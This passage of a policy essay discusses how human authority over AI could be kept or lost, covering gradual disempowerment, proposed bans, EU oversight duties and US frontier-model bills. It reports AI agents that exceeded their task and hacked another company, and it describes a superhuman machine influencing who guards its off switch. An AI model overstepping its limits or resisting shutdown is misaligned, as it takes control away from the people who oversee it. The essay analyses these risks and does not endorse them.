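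Armed forces feel this pressure strongly. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that commanders will replace human operators with AI systems that are faster and possibly cheaper, until operations become too complex for people to oversee. It suggests each nation should insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their weapons.

Governments have reason to worry about whether an enemy's officers have enough authority, though they usually do not. In September 1983 a Soviet computer system reported that American missiles were coming. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning false and reported a malfunction. Americans were safer because an enemy officer could disregard the computer. An agreement to preserve this freedom would be hard to enforce, though, because a weapon that waits for a person's approval may look the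 same from outside as one that does not.

### Losing influence by being replaced

Cade's leaders choose to consult a machine, but in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of civilisation even if AI improved only gradually and no machine tried to seize power. They think economies, states and cultures have kept serving human interests only because they needed people to take part. If machines can do nearly everything better or more cheaply, that need disappears.

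Companies pay people because they need workers, and people influence what companies make by spending their wages. A company that keeps human workers when its competitors use cheaper machines may go out of business. As wages shrink, people who live on them lose influence.

The state has depended on people as taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want, as is already true of some governments with large oil revenues. If machines also do the work of police and officials, nobody inside the government is left to refuse an order. On this view, even officials who cling to their posts for selfish reasons may protect the public, because a ruler who needs them has to keep them willing to obey.

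Culture could change in a similar way. So far, people have produced the stories and beliefs that spread among them, and have usually kept each other company. Once machines produce most of what people read and watch, and provide much of their companionship, ideas can spread widely without being good for anyone.

Each of these changes makes the others harder to reverse. Voters might want to tax AI companies to protect wages, but by then the companies could have enough money to influence the law and public opinion.

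*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for early signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand carried a severe risk of distorting what users believed or valued, or of leading them to act against their own values. The paper does not treat deference to AI as harmful in itself. It predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with machines acting alone. If these teams win through efficiency but their work stops reflecting their human members' values, important work could drift away from human values while people still put their names to it.

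Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the theory of gradual disempowerment leaves out resistance, because every feedback loop in it makes matters worse and people mostly look on. He points to the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and to writers and other creative workers who have used strikes and collective bargaining to demand limits on AI. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to take different paths because their institutions differ.

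These examples show that people resist, but they do not always win. The Luddites failed to stop the machines, and the British government sent soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Strikes also depend on employers needing the strikers' labour, and Kulveit and colleagues predict that employers will need fewer people. Jedlička's argument is more persuasive about the period before that happens. He thinks the mere expectation of superhuman machines could cause a social upheaval, and people who act early could still withhold labour that employers need.

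Another criticism is that power would go to a few people instead of to machines. Shareholders would still own the companies, and an owner with a reliable AI adviser could ask whether humans were losing control and how to prevent it. This is plausible, but it would do little to reassure people who owned no shares. The adviser would also help only those who asked and were willing to act on the answer.

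How fast human authority shrinks depends partly on how quickly organisations change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving fast, but they argue that human and organisational change, more than capability, will set the pace of its effects. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Much of what politicians and clergy do is open-ended, so if this gap lasts, they may keep their work longer than tax inspectors. The three researchers want institutional reform, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

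Slow institutions give people time to object, but they are also slow to act on objections. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He points out that in four years AI went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A government that takes ten years to adopt a machine may need as long to pass a law about it, and competition could force companies and armies to move faster than legislators.

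### Destroying or banning the machines

In an 1863 newspaper article, *Darwin among the machines*, the English writer Samuel Butler predicted that machines would eventually hold "the real supremacy over the world", and called on people to destroy every one of them. He added that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun.

In Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), a scholar in a remote country warns that machines "serve that they may rule", meaning that people come to depend on whatever is useful to them. The country destroys every machine invented in the previous 271 years, a cutoff it settles on after years of argument over a type of laundry mangle. Supporters and opponents of machines then fight a civil war that reportedly kills half the population.

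Butler was joking about the mangle, but anyone who writes a ban has to decide what it covers. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban American companies from developing or deploying superintelligence. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), their summary defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that could dominate humans, for instance by overthrowing the government. The first part is hard to apply because AI already outperforms nearly everyone at some tasks and does worse than most people at others. A court would need to know which tasks count.

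A ban that worked everywhere would prevent Cade's race to hand over control, but a ban in one country could leave that country facing a rival with a better machine. Butler's imaginary country could manage without machines because mountains hid it from its neighbours. A ban on superintelligence would also do little about gradual disempowerment, because a company that wants to replace a clerk needs only a machine that does the clerk's job more cheaply.

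### One oracle for the whole world

In his 1962 essay, I. J. Good worried that several superhuman oracles might come into conflict, so he wanted a single one under the United Nations. If America and Russia built the first two, he thought the machines could hold a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and would presumably decide to connect themselves into one. He called this a possible route to world government. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), an American and a Soviet machine link up and use nuclear weapons to force humanity to obey.

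A single oracle would end the race between nations, provided no government secretly built another. But people would have no second machine to check the oracle's answers. The officials who controlled it would also hold the position Dubarle feared, that of the best-informed player in every game. In Good's version, the machines decide to merge, so humans would not make the important decision to create the single oracle.

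Good also saw how people might come to depend on the oracle. He thought the machines would have to give useful political and economic advice to make up for problems they had caused, such as overpopulation after the end of disease and unemployment caused by robots. A government in this position could not easily stop consulting the machine, because it would need the machine's help with those problems.

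### Machines that accept being overruled

In 1970, Good argued that people could not rely on switching off a superhuman machine, because it could influence who guarded the switch. He concluded that people should watch the machine's "motivation", "just as we should with politicians". He wanted an association to study the problem, and hoped people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980.

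The comparison with politicians is only partly helpful, because voters can judge politicians by their record and remove them, while a machine that chose its own guards might be impossible to remove. Good motives are not enough to protect human authority. In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots that exist to serve and obey people and guard them from harm interfere in every part of life and lobotomise anyone who resists. For people to stay in charge, a machine must also let them overrule it when it thinks they are wrong.

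Microsoft tried to write such a rule in September 2026, when it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. As *THE Journal* reported, the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, but planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

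The rule about workarounds addresses a real problem. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI went beyond their assigned task and hacked another technology company, Hugging Face, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. But a written code controls a model only if training makes the model follow it. WLRN reports that the AI Kill Switch Act, proposed by members of Congress Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would also require developers by law to maintain ways of suspending advanced systems or shutting them down. A working switch would be useful against today's systems, but Good's objection still applies to a machine that can influence the people in charge of it.

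Human authority could shrink in the ways that Cade and Kulveit describe even if machines obeyed perfectly. Cade's leaders could have the power to shut down their machine but never dare to use it while a rival's was still running. A company's machine could accept every order and still do the work of a thousand employees. The rulers of the state in Dubarle's warning would prefer an obedient machine because they want more control over everyone else. Microsoft's ranking would also lose it sales if customers preferred a competitor's model that finished more tasks.

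### The European duty of oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that humans be able to override systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples, including software that scores exams, sorts job applications or rates people's credit, and safety components in transport and surgical robots.

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current wording. Providers must design a high-risk system so that the people who oversee it can:

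- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this second check for police and border control.

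The Act came into force in August 2024, but as of December 2026 nobody has to comply with Article 14. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the duty to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legislators cited the late arrival of technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The new dates are fixed, so Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan on a further extension.

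Systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless someone changes their design significantly. Those meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A welfare office, the kind of office involved in the Dutch childcare scandal, could therefore use an older system without meeting the duty until six years after the Act came into force.

When the duty does apply, it will protect the right to override but not guarantee that people use it well. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes an expert's warning that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea". One difficulty is staying alert when mistakes are rare. If a machine makes 200 mistakes in 1,000 cases, an overseer meets one about every five cases, but if it makes only ten, the overseer has to check about 100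 cases to find one and may have stopped looking by then. In the earlier benefits-office example, human review also introduced more errors than it removed.

Overseers can also run short of time. One who spends five minutes on each case can examine 96 in an eight-hour day. If the machine decides 10,000 cases a day, that person sees fewer than 1% of them. Someone who approves the rest unread remains responsible for them in the Vatican's view, but has almost no influence over them. Article 14 requires oversight to be proportionate to the risk and to the machine's autonomy, so regulators could insist on more staff. An office that bought the machine to save on staff would have a reason to resist the expense.

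The Act also leaves out the situation that worried Cade. It does not cover AI used only for military or national security purposes, and a prime minister who asks a general-purpose chatbot about economic policy is not clearly using a high-risk system. Article 14 is most useful to someone challenging a particular decision, such as the rejection of a job application, because it helps ensure that a human could reverse the decision.

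### Testing and blocking powerful models

American proposals focus more on whether companies should release or even train the most powerful models. On 30 November 2026 Amodei outlined legislation that would require risk assessments before companies trained such models or used them internally. Independent testers would examine the models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Evaluators would work inside companies, with the same kind of access as employees. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a stronger one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

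Members of Congress had proposed three comparable bills by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None is law, and they differ in how much they would require.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
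| FRONTIER Act, revised | Representative Lori Trahan | The least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators work inside companies, and the government can limit how fast capabilities grow |

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. The White House's AI task force has already given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

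These plans do not fit the bureaucratic objection well, because politicians and the head of a company that builds the machines want to give officials more power. The new officials would also depend on specialists, as Weber's ministers did. Evaluators inside the companies are meant to reduce this dependence by letting outsiders see directly how developers train and use their models.

Rules that bind every American developer would weaken the pressure on each to cut corners before its competitors do, but they would not bind foreign governments. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", which closely resembles Cade's 1966 argument. In September he proposed that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones while restricting China's access to advanced chips. In the game between two nations, an agreement held only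 if each side could usually detect cheating. Embedded evaluators could provide evidence of cheating within one country, but China and the United States would each have to admit inspectors whom the other trusted.

The critics disagree about how far Amodei's proposals would go. Casar responded to the proposals by renewing his call for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's own race towards superintelligence encourages other companies to race too, even if Anthropic also encourages them to adopt better safety practices. In October, Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticised a leaked bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. He thought it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it harder to stop the release of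 a dangerous model. Amodei's November outline includes a power to block unsafe models, but it deserves close reading because Anthropic would itself be subject to that power.

Blocking dangerous models would also do little to prevent gradual disempowerment. A model could pass every safety test and still replace the workers, clerks and soldiers whose cooperation governments now need. Limits on how fast capabilities grow would give people more time to respond. They might use that time to spread ownership of the machines or reserve some jobs for humans, though both would put a country at a disadvantage if its rivals did neither. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

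### Whether losing authority would be bad

All these remedies assume that human authority is worth keeping, but some of it does harm. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales uses a cruel dictator's loss of power to show how complicated the question is. He also asks whether humans must lose power if AI systems gain it. He defines power roughly as anything that helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of goals, such as money or useful technology. On this definition, machines could gain power without people losing any, because both could have more money and better technology.

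Smaller losses of authority can be good too. A benefits applicant gains if a machine replaces an official who makes four times as many mistakes, and Albanians would gain if Diella awarded contracts more honestly than the people who used to do it.

Some people make a bolder argument, comparing humanity to the European aristocracy. Aristocrats lost much of their power during the Industrial Revolution, yet many stayed comfortable and nearly everyone else became better off. If the law protected people's property, they could live on investments and trade with machines, much as pensioners live well without working. Some supporters add that the machines might have interests that deserve respect. Butler had similarly suggested in 1863 that people might be better off as the machines' domestic animals than they had been in the wild.

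Suppose humans and machines start with equal wealth, and human wealth grows by 5% a year while the machines' wealth grows by 10%. After 50 years people are more than 11 times as rich, but their share of all wealth has fallen from half to about 9%. Whether this is a disaster depends on what the machines do with the other 91%. If the machines want the same land and energy as people, they can outbid people for it. People could keep up by having machines manage their investments, as long as those machines worked faithfully for them.

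The comparison with aristocrats also overlooks that the people who replaced them were human beings, who needed food and clean air as much as the aristocrats did and lived under the same laws. Pensioners are safe because workers and voters, many of whom expect to retire themselves, support the laws that protect them. Machines would have no such reason to respect human property unless people had managed to give them one.

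The most serious reply concerns how people would lose control. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* accepts that a future run by machines need not be a catastrophe, but considers a good one very hard to achieve, especially if people lose control without intending to. People who transfer authority deliberately can choose what to transfer, set conditions and try the arrangement for a while, but if they lose it through a long series of sensible purchases and staff cuts, they may never discuss the conditions. They would then have nobody to put Estlund's question to, because no expert would have asked for the right to rule.
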